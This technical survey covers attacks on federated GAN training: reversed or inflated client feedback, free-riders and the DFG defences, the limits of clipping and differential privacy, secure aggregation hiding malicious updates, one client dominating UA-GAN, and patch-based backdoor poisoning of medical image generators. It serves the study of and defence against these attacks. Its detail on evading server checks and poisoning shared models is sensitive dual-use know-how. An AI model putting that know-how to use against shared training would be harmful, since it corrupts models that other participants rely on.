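The following numbers are an illustration and not an experiment. Ten clients would all send feedback that leads to the same generator gradient, $g$. Two of them reverse its sign. The average is

$$\frac{8g - 2g}{10} = 0.6\,g,$$

so 60% of the signal remains. With plain gradient descent, the generator would still move in the right direction but 40% more slowly. Five such clients would stop it altogether.

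Clients can also change the size of their feedback. If one client sends $-Mg$ and the other nine send $g$, the average is $(9-M)g/10$. The one client cancels the other nine when $M = 9$ and reverses the update when $M > 9$. As with FedAvg, averaging alone does not limit $M$.

The optimiser alters these results. Hardy and colleagues updated the generator with Adam, which does limit the size of each step. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, defined it through two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

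$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 .$$

The step is $\alpha\, m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, apart from a correction that matters early in training and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every gradient by the same positive number scales $m_t$ and $\sqrt{v_t}$ equally, so the step stays the same. A typical step is at most about $\alpha$, and the default settings of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$ limit it to about $3.2\,\alpha$ even after a sudden spike in the gradients.

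Without noise, Adam would therefore undo the slowdown in the example with two reversed signs, because a gradient of $0.6g$ gives the same step as $g$ once the running averages have adjusted. But real feedback is noisy, and reversing two clients' signs weakens the part that all ten clients share without weakening the noise. When noise dominates the gradient, the useful part of Adam's step shrinks by close to 40%.

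Adam makes the effect of the client that sends $-Mg$ change more abruptly as $M$ grows. The average is $0.1g$ at $M = 8$ and $-0.1g$ at $M = 10$. Plain gradient descent would move the generator slowly forwards in the first case and slowly backwards in the second. Adam rescales both averages to full-sized steps, so without noise the generator switches from training normally to moving in the wrong direction at the same speed. Adam limits the size of each step but not its direction, so a client that keeps sending very large feedback controls the direction of every step.

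A single very large message also has a lasting effect, because $v_t$ is slow to forget it. Suppose that one message makes the averaged gradient 1,000 times its usual size for one iteration, and that all later feedback is honest. With the default settings:

- Momentum from the spike moves the parameter by a total of about 32 full-sized steps over the next few dozen iterations.
- Immediately after the spike, $\sqrt{v_t}$ is about 32 times the usual gradient, so honest feedback moves the parameter by only about 3% of a normal step.
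- About 6,900 iterations pass before the spike's contribution to $\sqrt{v_t}$ has shrunk to the size of an ordinary gradient.

A client could thus hold up most of a 50,000-iteration run with about ten messages. How long each spike's effect lasts depends heavily on $\beta_2$. For celebrity photographs, Hardy and colleagues trained the MD-GAN generator with $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 0.9$. With these settings, the same spike would slow honest training even more at first, but its effect would fade in about 110 iterations. Capping the size of each client's feedback would prevent such spikes, but it would not stop clients from reversing the sign of normal-sized feedback.

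### Free-riders: clients with no data

The experiments on bad clients in MD-GAN concern free-riders, which have no data but want a copy of the finished generator. They don't want to damage it because they hope to use it. In *Attacks and Defenses for Free-Riders in Multi-Discriminator GAN*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2022) simulated free-riders that compute their feedback using an untrained discriminator with random weights. If clients swap discriminators, a free-rider uses the one it receives instead.

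Five honest clients held 5,000 images each, spread evenly over all classes. Zhao and colleagues added between zero and five free-riders and trained for 100 rounds. The FIDs on MNIST, averaged over three runs, were as follows.

| Free-riders | Without swapping | With swapping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.98 | 74.05 |
| 1 | 80.76 | 81.60 |
| 2 | 83.39 | 85.96 |
| 3 | 87.34 | 89.02 |
| 4 | 92.96 | 95.76 |
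| 5 | 99.67 | 104.43 |

Five free-riders raised the FID by 29% without swapping and by 41% with it. Swapping helped when every client was honest, but a single free-rider made it harmful. Zhao and colleagues explain that an honest client that swaps with a free-rider loses all the training its discriminator has had. The amount of honest data was the same in every row, so the damage came from the free-riders' feedback rather than a shortage of real images.

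An untrained discriminator with random weights still scores some images higher than others, for reasons unrelated to the real data. An honest client's discriminator changes as the generator improves, but the free-rider never trains its own, so this bias stays the same from round to round. Its feedback therefore doesn't average out and keeps pushing the generator in the same irrelevant direction. A fixed random network is probably worse for the generator than fresh random noise, although Zhao and colleagues did not compare the two.

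In each training run, the server updated the generator only 200 times, twice per round, compared with 50,000 times in Hardy and colleagues' main experiments. Longer runs might have given the honest clients more time to correct the generator, or the free-riders more time to damage it.

### DFG and DFG+

In DFG, Zhao and colleagues' defence, the server sends all clients the same 500 generated images, called the probe set, every ten rounds. Each client returns the 500 scores that its discriminator gives these images. The server also creates a random, untrained discriminator, called the detector, and runs the probe set through it. It then uses 2-means clustering to sort all the lists of scores, including the detector's, into two groups of similar lists. The server treats every client in the detector's group as a free-rider and ignores its feedback.

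The server needs the detector because clustering always produces two groups, even when every client is honest. If there are no free-riders, the detector should end up in a group of its own, and the server then excludes nobody. Zhao and colleagues also tried a version without the detector, which excluded the group whose members were farther from the other clients. That version excluded honest clients when there were no free-riders. With five free-riders on CIFAR-10 and no swapping, it found only about 11% of them, and most of the clients it excluded were honest. The free-riders' random networks were about as similar to one another as the honest networks were, so similarity alone did not identify the free-riders' group.

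DFG+ extends the defence to swapping. The server sends each client the distances between that client's scores and every other client's. An honest client can use its own scores as a reference. It splits the distances into two groups, assumes the clients in the closer group are honest, and refuses to swap with the others.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set of photographs with 100 classes), DFG found every free-rider and never excluded an honest client. DFG+ blocked every swap between an honest client and a free-rider, but none between honest clients. The table gives the FIDs on CIFAR-10.

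| Free-riders | No swapping, no defence | No swapping, DFG | Swapping, no defence | Swapping, DFG+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.59 | 78.15 | 78.36 | 78.83 |
| 1 | 81.71 | 80.32 | 90.36 | 80.31 |
| 3 | 86.06 | 82.34 | 95.70 | 81.89 |
| 5 | 95.67 | 85.96 | 101.98 | 86.01 |

Averaged over one to five free-riders, the defences lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 by 5.8% without swapping and 13.2% with it. On CIFAR-100 the reductions were 5.2% and 11.5%. (The paper's abstract attaches these percentages to the wrong datasets, as its own results table shows.)

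Perfect detection did not bring the FID back to its original level. With five free-riders and no swapping, DFG removed only a little over half of the increase. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rest to the ten rounds before the first probe. If they are right, the damage from about 20 bad updates persisted through 180 clean ones, and an earlier first probe might have helped.

### Free-riders that are harder to recognise

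The perfect detection rate came from an easy test. All the free-riders drew their random weights by the same method as the detector, called Kaiming initialisation. Zhao and colleagues expected that free-riders who knew about the defence would still stand out, but left this for later work. They took it up in a revised study, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Free-Riders Attacks in Distributed Generative Adversarial Networks*, which tested three kinds of free-rider:

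- Lazy free-riders still use random weights, but draw them by one of four different methods.
- Some free-riders train a discriminator on the images that the server sends, treating them as real and random pixels as fake.
- Others use a discriminator that somebody has already trained on another dataset.

The server also now has two reference discriminators, one untrained and one that it trains on 5,000 real images of its own. It separates the clients either by clustering or with an isolation forest, an outlier-detection method. The table shows the FIDs on CIFAR-10 with five honest clients and no swapping. The DFG figures are for the isolation forest.

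| Free-riders | Lazy, no defence | Lazy, DFG | Trained on generated images, no defence | Trained on generated images, DFG | Pre-trained, no defence | Pre-trained, DFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.6 | 77.9 |
| 1 | 146.5 | 80.5 | 144.1 | 98.2 | 87.6 | 85.9 |
| 2 | 390.9 | 92.6 | 299.8 | 106.8 | 107.1 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 454.1 | 128.7 | 449.8 | 129.2 | 174.3 | 139.6 |
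| 10 | 470.8 | 140.2 | 470.1 | 135.6 | 475.9 | 143.8 |

In the later study, two lazy free-riders among seven clients ruined the generator, whereas in the earlier one five among ten raised the FID only to 95.67. The free-riders' starting weights seem the most likely explanation, though the two studies may differ in other respects. Kaiming initialisation scales the weights so that signals neither grow nor shrink much from layer to layer. Two of the new methods instead draw the weights from plain uniform and normal distributions. If this made the weights much larger, the free-riders' feedback would also have been much larger and could have outweighed the honest clients'. Zhao and colleagues do not report the size of the feedback, so this remains a guess.

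The detection results fit that guess. On CIFAR-10 with five lazy free-riders, the isolation forest found only 62% of them, yet the FID fell from 454.1 to 128.7. The free-riders it missed must have been much less harmful than the ones it caught, perhaps because the most extreme discriminators were both the easiest to spot and the most damaging.

Swapping weakened the defence when free-riders were in the majority, because it gave them trained discriminators that made them look honest from then on. With ten lazy free-riders and five honest clients, DFG detected at most 15% of the free-riders, and the FID stayed above 425.

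DFG failed in another way when free-riders used pre-trained discriminators. In one test, the free-riders' discriminator had already trained on all of CIFAR-100, the dataset from which the honest clients drew their images. One such free-rider did no harm, and with one to four of them, DFG mostly made the generator worse. With three, for example, the FID was 118.9 without a defence and 131.0 with the clustering version of DFG. The free-riders gave similar scores because they had all started from the same network. The honest clients' discriminators varied more early in training, so DFG sometimes wrongly classified them as outliers and excluded useful feedback.

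### A malicious client can pass the probe

DFG looks for clients whose discriminators seem untrained, but a malicious client's discriminator may be trained. A hospital that wants to corrupt the generator may have plenty of real data and can train a discriminator on it exactly as the protocol requires. The discriminator's scores on the probe set will then resemble those from honest clients.

A malicious client with a good discriminator can still send bad feedback, because DFG checks the client's scores, but the generator learns from derivatives. The scores do not determine the derivatives, so the server cannot calculate what feedback an honest client would have sent. The malicious client can use its discriminator to answer the probe and then send reversed feedback, or feedback that pulls the images towards a target. It also knows when it is being tested, since the server asks for scores only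 during a probe. Zhao and colleagues leave the problem of clients that try to damage the generator to future work.

The trained reference discriminator in the revised DFG doesn't solve this, because the server uses it only to compare scores. It also requires the server to hold thousands of real images, which would probably have to come from a public dataset.

The server could instead request feedback on a shared batch and compare the derivatives directly, but it would still need an estimate of how much feedback normally varies among honest clients. In both studies, every honest client had an even mix of all the classes, which made honest discriminators about as alike as they could be. With clients like those that held only digits or only clothing, honest feedback on the same image would point in different directions.

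## DP-FedAvg-GAN and UA-GAN: combining the clients' discriminators at the server

In DP-FedAvg-GAN and UA-GAN, the server combines the clients' discriminators into one and trains its own generator against it. A client can influence the generator only by changing what the combined discriminator accepts as real. DP-FedAvg-GAN averages the clients' changes to the discriminator's weights and caps the size of each change. UA-GAN combines the discriminators' scores, giving confident clients far more weight than doubtful ones.

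### One round of DP-FedAvg-GAN

Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, designed DP-FedAvg-GAN for engineers who need to find faults in data that they are not allowed to look at, such as photographs on users' phones. Instead of real images, the engineers inspect generated ones. A round has five steps:

1. The server picks $m$ clients at random and sends each of them the current discriminator and generator.
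2. Each client generates some fake images, trains the discriminator for a few steps on these and its own real images, and computes the total change $\Delta_k$ in the discriminator's weights.
3. If this change is longer than a cap $S$, the client shrinks it to length $S$ without altering its direction.
4. The server averages the changes, adds random noise, and applies the result to its discriminator.
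5. The server trains the generator for a few steps against the new discriminator.

The discriminator update is

$$\theta_D \leftarrow \theta_D + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k}\Delta_k\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{S}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\right) + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I), \qquad \sigma = \frac{zS}{m},$$

where $z$ sets the strength of the noise. Clients receive the full generator in every round, so a malicious client can work out in advance how a change to the discriminator would affect it.

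### The privacy argument

The cap and the noise are there to provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can depend on any one participant. A training procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private for clients if

$$\Pr[M(d)\in E] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in E] + \delta$$

for every set of outcomes $E$ and any two groups of clients $d$ and $d'$ that differ by one client. Small values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that nobody can tell from the trained model whether a particular client took part. The cap ensures that one client moves the average by at most $S/m$, and noise of about that size hides the movement.

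Only the discriminator needs this treatment, because computation on a differentially private result cannot weaken its privacy guarantee unless it uses the private data again. The server trains the generator without that data, so the discriminator's guarantee also covers the generator.

Augenstein and colleagues simulated training with ten clients per round, $S = 0.1$ and $z = 0.01$. This gave an $\epsilon$ of about ten million, which is no protection. They calculated that with 1,000 clients per round and $z = 1$, $\epsilon$ would fall to between 1.48 and 2.38, depending on how many phones were eligible, but they did not run training at that scale.

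In both cases, the noise added to the average has a standard deviation of 0.0001 per weight. Privacy improves because each client's contribution is 100 times smaller. Ten hospitals would need 100 times as much noise to reach $z = 1$, which might well ruin the generator. Schram, Wang and Liang (2022) reran the simulation in *Using Autoencoders on Differentially Private Federated Learning GANs* and measured an FID of about 200, so the images were rough even with weak noise.

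### A data fault that appeared in the generated images

Augenstein and colleagues tested the method on a hypothetical banking app that reads handwriting on photographed cheques. A faulty update swaps black and white in the images on half of the phones, and the app's classifier begins to misread characters. The engineers can see the error rate rise, but they can't see the images that cause it.

The simulation used handwritten letters and digits from 3,400 writers, each representing one phone. Augenstein and colleagues separated the phones on which the classifier did unusually well from those on which it did badly, and trained a separate GAN on each group for 1,000 rounds. One generator's images had black and white reversed, which made the fault obvious. The difference disappeared when they fixed the fault and trained again. Grouping individual images, rather than phones, by whether the classifier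 had read them correctly also worked.

Every phone in this experiment followed the protocol, but the fault still affected the generator. Capping the updates and adding noise did not filter it out, because training on reversed images produces updates of ordinary size. Deliberately altered images could affect the generator in the same way.

But the experiment does not show that a small minority can do this. The low-accuracy group contained 2,125 phones, which would match all 1,700 faulty phones plus the worst-performing quarter of the 1,700 sound ones. If that is the breakdown, 80% of the phones that trained this GAN had the fault. Augenstein and colleagues list the smallest detectable share as an open question, and note that GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator stops producing some kinds of sample.

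They did vary the share of bad data in a related experiment with language models. A fault joined the first two words of some sentences into one, and a model trained on words outside the normal vocabulary then generated new examples of such words. When the fault affected 10% of sentences, nine of the model's 20 most likely words were joined pairs such as "i have", but none were when it affected 1%. The share at which bad data becomes visible in the most common output may be different for a GAN.

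### What a cap on updates limits

Suppose that ten clients take part in a round and two of them are malicious. They pull hardest when both send updates of length $S$ in the same direction, which moves the averaged discriminator by

$$\frac{S+S}{10} = 0.2S .$$

Without a cap, a single client could move it any distance.

In Augenstein and colleagues' algorithm, each client caps its own update as the last step of its routine. That is adequate for protecting honest clients' privacy, but a malicious client can skip the step, so the server would have to cap the updates again when they arrive to enforce the limit.

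The cap must also be close to the size of honest updates. If the eight honest clients send updates of length $0.2S$, they move the average by at most $0.16S$, less than the two malicious clients can. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested different caps on a classifier of handwritten digits in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*. One malicious client among the 30 in each round tried to make the classifier label certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, nine in ten honest updates were shorter than 2. A cap of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A cap of 5 did not stop it, although adding a little noise helped.

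*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports a less favourable result for a model that predicts the next word. Caps and noise strong enough to defeat the attack also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. The two results concern different tasks and attacks, and neither involves a generator. Sun and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can plan over several rounds may find better strategies than the ones they tried.

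Capping how far the discriminator can move in one round does not limit how far the generator eventually moves. Suppose the discriminator scores a one-pixel image $x$ as $\psi x$, the correct value of $\psi$ is 0, and the server moves the generator's output by $c\psi$ in each round. Suppose also that honest clients do not correct $\psi$. If two malicious clients raise $\psi$ by $0.2S$ once, the generator drifts by $0.2cS$ in every round, or $10cS$ after 50 rounds. If they raise it by $0.2S$ in every round, $\psi$ keeps growing and the generator moves by $255cS$ in the same time. Honest clients would normally move $\psi$ back toward 0, but the cap does not guarantee that they correct it enough.

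Noise adds a different kind of limit that does carry over to the generator. Differential privacy restricts how much one client can change the probability of any outcome, including the one the attacker wants. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, used this to prove limits on what malicious clients can do to a classifier, whatever attack they choose. In their algorithm, the server caps the clients' updates. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of malicious clients $k$ grows, because $\epsilon$ becomes $k\epsilon$.

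With Augenstein and colleagues' $\epsilon$ of 2.38, one malicious client could raise the probability of an outcome from 0.1% to at most 1.1%, and two could raise it to at most 12%. With three, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the probability, although three phones among 250,000 would surely have a much smaller effect.

Larger groups could overcome the noise in practice too. With 1,000 clients per round and $z = 1$, the noise in any direction is typically as large as one client's maximum pull. If 1% of the clients are malicious, about ten take part in each round, and their combined pull can be about ten times the noise. Their pulls also add up from round to round, while the noise partly cancels. After 100 rounds, the malicious clients' total pull could be 1,000 times one client's maximum, while the accumulated noise would typically be only about ten times that maximum.

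Xie and colleagues found that a moderate amount of privacy noise strengthened their guarantee for a classifier's individual predictions, but too much weakened it by damaging the classifier. The guarantee also covered fewer attackers when clients' data differed more.

### Secure aggregation hides individual updates

A server that caps or compares updates has to see them, but an update can reveal private data. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) give the example of a phone keyboard model in which some weights change only when the user types a particular word, so the server could tell which words the user had recently typed. Their solution, secure aggregation, lets the server learn only the sum of the updates.

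Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so these masks cancel in the sum. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 2, 5 and 3, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, as on a clock. The secret numbers are 40 for A and B, 17 for A and C, and 68 for B and C.

| Client | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
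| A | 2 | +40 +17 | 59 |
| B | 5 | −40 +68 | 33 |
| C | 3 | −17 −68 | 18 |

The three messages add up to 110, which wraps around to 10, the correct sum. In the full protocol, clients also hold shares of one another's secrets, so the server can remove the leftover masks if a phone loses its connection. The version by Bonawitz and colleagues works even if up to a third of the clients drop out, but they analysed it only for clients that follow the protocol.

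If C is malicious and enters 90 instead of 3, the server receives 5 from C, which looks no more suspicious than the other two messages. The sum is now 97, but the server cannot tell which client inflated it, cap C's update or compare it with the others. Tijani, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *LiBRA* that the usual rules for filtering out suspect clients require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

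In large systems, the server sees slightly more than one total. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's system, explains that the resources needed for secure aggregation grow with the square of the number of clients. This limits each group to a few hundred clients, so the system computes a separate sum for each group. A server could notice that one group's sum is unusual, but it could not tell which client was responsible.

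Cryptography can restore the cap. As *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes, secure aggregation protects only confidentiality, but a client can add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its update obeys a rule without revealing the update. Sun and colleagues considered efficient proofs of this kind an open problem in 2019. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) made them more practical. Clients prove that their updates stay within a length limit, and the server can complete the sum even if some clients cheat. Each sum takes three exchanges between server and clients, compared with 9 to 13 for an earlier system with 1,000 clients.

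Malicious clients can still send any update within the limit, so two of the ten clients in the example could move the discriminator by $0.2S$. A proof that an update's length is within the limit does not show that the update came from honest training on genuine images.

### UA-GAN combines odds

Zhang and colleagues designed UA-GAN to learn the mixture of all clients' data, which averaging generator weights may fail to do. The discriminators stay with the clients. The server sends every client the same batch of generated images, and client $j$ trains its discriminator $D_j$ on these and its own data. For each generated image $x$, the client then returns the score $D_j(x)$ and its derivatives with respect to the pixels.

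The server does not average the scores. It converts each one into odds, $D/(1-D)$, so that a score of 0.5 becomes 1 and a score of 0.9 becomes 9. It then takes a weighted sum of the odds and converts the result back into a score:

$$O(x) = \sum_j \pi_j\,\frac{D_j(x)}{1-D_j(x)}, \qquad D_{ua}(x) = \frac{O(x)}{1+O(x)},$$

where $\pi_j$ is the client's share of the data. The generator trains against $D_{ua}$ as if it were an ordinary discriminator.

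This rule recovers the mixture because of the form of an ideal discriminator. If client $j$'s data have distribution $p_j$ and the generator's samples have distribution $q$, the client's ideal score is $p_j/(p_j+q)$, and its odds are simply $p_j/q$. The weighted sum is then

$$O = \sum_j \pi_j\,\frac{p_j}{q} = \frac{p}{q},$$

where $p$ is the mixture. These are the odds that an ideal discriminator would give if it had trained on everyone's data together, so the generator has the same target as in central training.

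Averaging the scores directly gives too low a result when only one client holds some kind of image. Suppose that one of ten equal clients has such images and that the generator already produces them at the right rate. An ideal central discriminator would score them 0.5, and the generator would not change. The discriminator of the client that holds them gives odds of 10, or a score of 0.91, while the other nine give scores of 0. The plain mean is 0.09, a score suited to obvious fakes, which pushes the generator away from producing these images. The odds rule averages the odds instead, giving $10/10 = 1$, which converts to a score of 0.5.

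### Tests on heterogeneous data

Zhang and colleagues tested conditional GANs on ten clients. In one test, every client held some FashionMNIST clothing images and one class of MNIST digit that no other client had. In the other, printed digits in many fonts replaced the clothing. They compared UA-GAN with MD-GAN and with Avg-GAN, which averages the discriminators' outputs. Accuracy in the table is again that of a classifier trained only on generated images.

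| Method | Clothing and digits: accuracy | Clothing and digits: FID | Fonts and digits: accuracy | Fonts and digits: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central GAN | 90.4% | 8.4 | 97.9% | 17.6 |
| Avg-GAN | 42.1% | 72.8 | 82.2% | 85.8 |
| MD-GAN | 34.9% | 102.0 | 48.0% | 69.6 |
| UA-GAN | 88.3% | 24.6 | 96.3% | 24.7 |

Avg-GAN learned only what all clients had in common and generated no handwritten digits, as expected from the example of the plain mean. UA-GAN generated both kinds of image. When every client held a random sample of all the data, the three federated methods performed about equally well, so the odds rule helps specifically when clients' data differ.

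UA-GAN's advantage shrank with more clients. When Zhang and colleagues split each client's data among five clients, making 50 in total, UA-GAN's accuracy fell to 62.6% and its FID rose to 53.3. It still beat the other two federated methods, whose accuracy was below 50%. Smaller datasets may have made the individual discriminators less reliable.

Zhang and colleagues proved that UA-GAN tolerates small errors in the clients' discriminators. If every client's odds are within a fraction $\delta$ of the ideal odds, where $\delta$ is at most 1/8, the error in the generator's distribution is at most proportional to $\delta$. This guarantee does not apply if a client reports odds thousands of times too high.

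### How one confident client can outweigh nine

The following example is an inference from UA-GAN's formula and not an experiment. Ten clients have equal weight. Nine of them give a generated image a score of 0.1, which means odds of 1/9 each. The tenth is malicious and reports 0.999, which means odds of 999. The plain mean of the scores is 0.19, so the image would still count as a likely fake. The odds rule gives

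$$O = \frac{9\cdot\tfrac19 + 999}{10} = 100, \qquad D_{ua} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99 ,$$

so the combined discriminator is almost certain that the image is real.

The same client also dominates the generator's gradient. On a single image, the generator's loss is $\log(1-D_{ua}) = -\log(1+O)$. A discriminator usually computes an unbounded score $s_j$ and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function, in which case its odds are $o_j = e^{s_j}$. Differentiating with respect to the pixels gives

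$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[-\log(1+O)\big] = -\sum_j \frac{\pi_j\,o_j}{1+O}\,\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x} .$$

Each client's derivatives therefore have a share $\pi_j o_j/O$ of the total weight. The table shows how the tenth client's share grows as its reported score rises and the other nine clients' scores stay at 0.1.

| Tenth client's score | Its odds | Plain mean | UA-GAN's combined score | Tenth client's share of the gradient weight |
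|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 99% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 99.9% |

A client can gain this much influence without being malicious. An untrained discriminator that scores every image at about 0.5 would get half of the weight in this example. Free-riders like those Zhao and colleagues added to MD-GAN might therefore do even more harm in UA-GAN.

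A malicious client can go further, because it reports its score and its derivatives separately and the server does not check that they agree. To turn derivatives of the score into derivatives of the odds, the server multiplies them by $1/(1-D_j)^2$. This factor is 1.23 for a score of 0.1 and a million for a score of 0.999. A malicious client can therefore report 0.999 and send any derivatives it chooses, and the server will amplify them about 810,000 times as much as those of an honest client that reports 0.1. Zhang and colleagues used Adam, so, as in MD-GAN, the malicious client could control the direction of the generator's steps but not their size.

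Low scores have much less effect. If the tenth client reports 0, the combined score falls only from 0.10 to 0.09. A client's score can make the server accept an image that all the others reject, but cannot make it reject one that the others accept.

All clients score the same images, so the server can easily see when one disagrees with the rest, but it cannot conclude from this that the client is lying. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the only client with a given digit should be far more confident than the other nine that images of it are real, and UA-GAN works well because it lets that client's score outweigh theirs.

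The server could cap the odds, but this would somewhat reduce the influence of honest clients with unusual data. In the earlier example, one honest client gave odds of 10 to images that only it held, and the correct combined score was 0.5. Capping each client's score at 0.9 would barely change that result, but would still leave a malicious client with 90% of the gradient weight in the table above. A cap at 0.5 would reduce that weight to 50%, but would also lower the combined score of the honest client's images to 0.09, the same as the plain mean.

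Nobody appears to have tested this weakness. All the clients in Zhang and colleagues' experiments were honest. *A Distributed Generative AI Approach for Heterogeneous Multi-Domain Environments under Data Sharing* compares UA-GAN with about 25 other distributed GANs on five criteria, none of which is resistance to malicious clients. In August 2026, Shah and Ghosh still described poisoning attacks on federated generative models as relatively underexplored.

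## Marked training images at one of four clients: an attack on medical image synthesis

The free-riders in Zhao and colleagues' experiments damaged the generator only as a side effect of having no data. Jin and Li (2022) tested a deliberate attack by one client in *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*. The client pasted a small coloured square into all its training images and otherwise followed the training procedure, which was enough to ruin the generator it shared with three honest clients. *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (Jin and Li, 2023) repeated the attack with labelled images and a second dataset, and compared several defences.

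### Private discriminators and a patch in the corner

The four clients represent medical institutions. Each trains its own generator and discriminator, but the server receives only the generators, which it combines with FedAvg. The clients keep their discriminators private because these train directly on patients' images, and anyone who saw their updates might be able to reconstruct some of those images.

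The 2022 experiment used 1,000 photographs of skin lesions per client from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. In 2023, Jin and Li used 3,297 lesion photographs, labelled benign or malignant, and 5,856 chest X-rays, labelled normal or pneumonia. They divided each set at random into four equal parts, so each client held about 824 lesion photographs or 1,464 X-rays. All images measured 256×256 pixels. In each of 200 rounds, the clients made one pass through their data and the server averaged their generators.

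The malicious client put the same patch in the bottom right corner of every image it held. On lesion images, the patch was a square of randomly coloured pixels, and on X-rays it was plain white. Patch sizes ranged from 16×16 pixels (0.39% of the image) to 64×64 (6.25%).

The attacker can change only its own training images. Jin and Li assume that the federation's organiser supplies trusted training software, so a client cannot tamper with its generator or the figures it reports. The attack is therefore pure data poisoning, and the attacker is much weaker than a Byzantine client.

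A hospital could even do this by accident. Jin and Li show real medical images with similar marks, including some from the skin-lesion collection itself. If one hospital's equipment stamped every image in the same place, its discriminator would have the same shortcut as the attacker's.

### The damage to the images

An ideal GAN reproduces the mixture of everything its discriminator treats as real. A quarter of the images in this federation had a patch, so in theory a quarter of the generated images should have had one too, and they should otherwise have looked normal. Instead, the generated lesions became unrecognisable. In the 2022 experiment, the smallest patch raised the FID from 121.76 to 393.86. (Even the first figure is high, so the images were rough before the attack.)

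The 2023 study measured the damage with LPIPS. With a 32×32 patch, the score rose from 0.67 to 1.04 for benign lesions and from 0.74 to 1.03 for malignant ones. On X-rays, all three patch sizes did serious damage.

| X-rays | No attack | 16×16 patch | 32×32 patch | 64×64 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Pneumonia | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

A larger patch did not reliably do more harm. Jin and Li suggest this is because the patch affects the shared generator only indirectly, through the malicious client's discriminator.

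LPIPS is an awkward measure here, because a generated lesion has no particular real lesion to match. Part of the 0.67 for the unattacked generator must reflect ordinary differences between lesions. A generator that drew the same typical lesion every time might score better. On X-rays, Jin and Li judged by eye that the 64×64 patch did the most damage, but it had the lowest average LPIPS of the three.

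Their tests with classifiers are better evidence of practical harm. They trained networks to tell benign lesions from malignant ones, and normal X-rays from pneumonia, using 1 to 500 real images per class. They then repeated the training with 1,000 synthetic images added per class. With one real photograph per class, the lesion classifier was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Adding good synthetic images raised this to 73%, the same accuracy as training on 500 real photographs per class alone.

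Adding images from the attacked generator to real training images made X-ray classifiers worse, however many real images were available. It made lesion classifiers worse once there were more than 200 real images.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning had little effect on classifiers in federations of institutions. A GAN seems more fragile, presumably because its training depends on a balance between two networks, but the attacker here also controlled a large share of the clients, one in four.

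### How a patch could ruin the generator

Jin and Li explain the collapse in three steps:

1. The malicious client's discriminator learns that real images have the patch and generated ones do not, so it can separate them without using anything else in the picture.
2. Its feedback no longer helps the client's generator to improve, and training at that client breaks down.
3. The server averages the resulting generator with the other three, which spreads the damage to every client.

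The 2022 experiment gives fairly direct evidence for the first step. The malicious discriminator's loss fell to nearly zero almost as soon as training began, while the honest discriminators' losses fluctuated as usual. All the clients had the same kind of images apart from the patch, so the patch is the only plausible cause. The third step is also well supported, since the generator is the only network a client shares. The generated images also recovered when the server reduced the malicious client's weight.

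The second step is an inference. Jin and Li saw that the malicious client's generator had a high loss, so its images failed to fool the discriminator. They did not report the gradients the generator received, and these could have become useless in more than one way.

Jin and Li give the generator's loss as $\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's score for a generated image. This loss is almost flat when the discriminator confidently rejects an image, so a generator trained with it would learn almost nothing from that image.

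But $\log(1-D)$ cannot exceed 0, which doesn't fit the paper's description of a loss that becomes large and may diverge. The usual alternative, $-\log D$, fits better because it has no upper limit. It gives the generator strong feedback on rejected images, which would probably push it mainly towards drawing the patch, since the discriminator would need little information from the lesion.

Weak feedback alone could not have done this much damage. If the malicious client's generator had stopped learning, the client would have returned the parameters it received, and the other three clients would still have improved the average, but more slowly. The Adam optimiser may partly explain the damage, because it takes full-sized steps even when gradients are weak and mostly noise. Those steps could have moved the malicious client's generator far in useless directions.

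Keeping the discriminators private probably made the attack more damaging. A single discriminator trained on all four clients' data would learn that only some real images have the patch. With separate discriminators, the malicious client's rejects every image without the patch and the honest clients' would learn to reject any image with it, so no generated image can pass all four.

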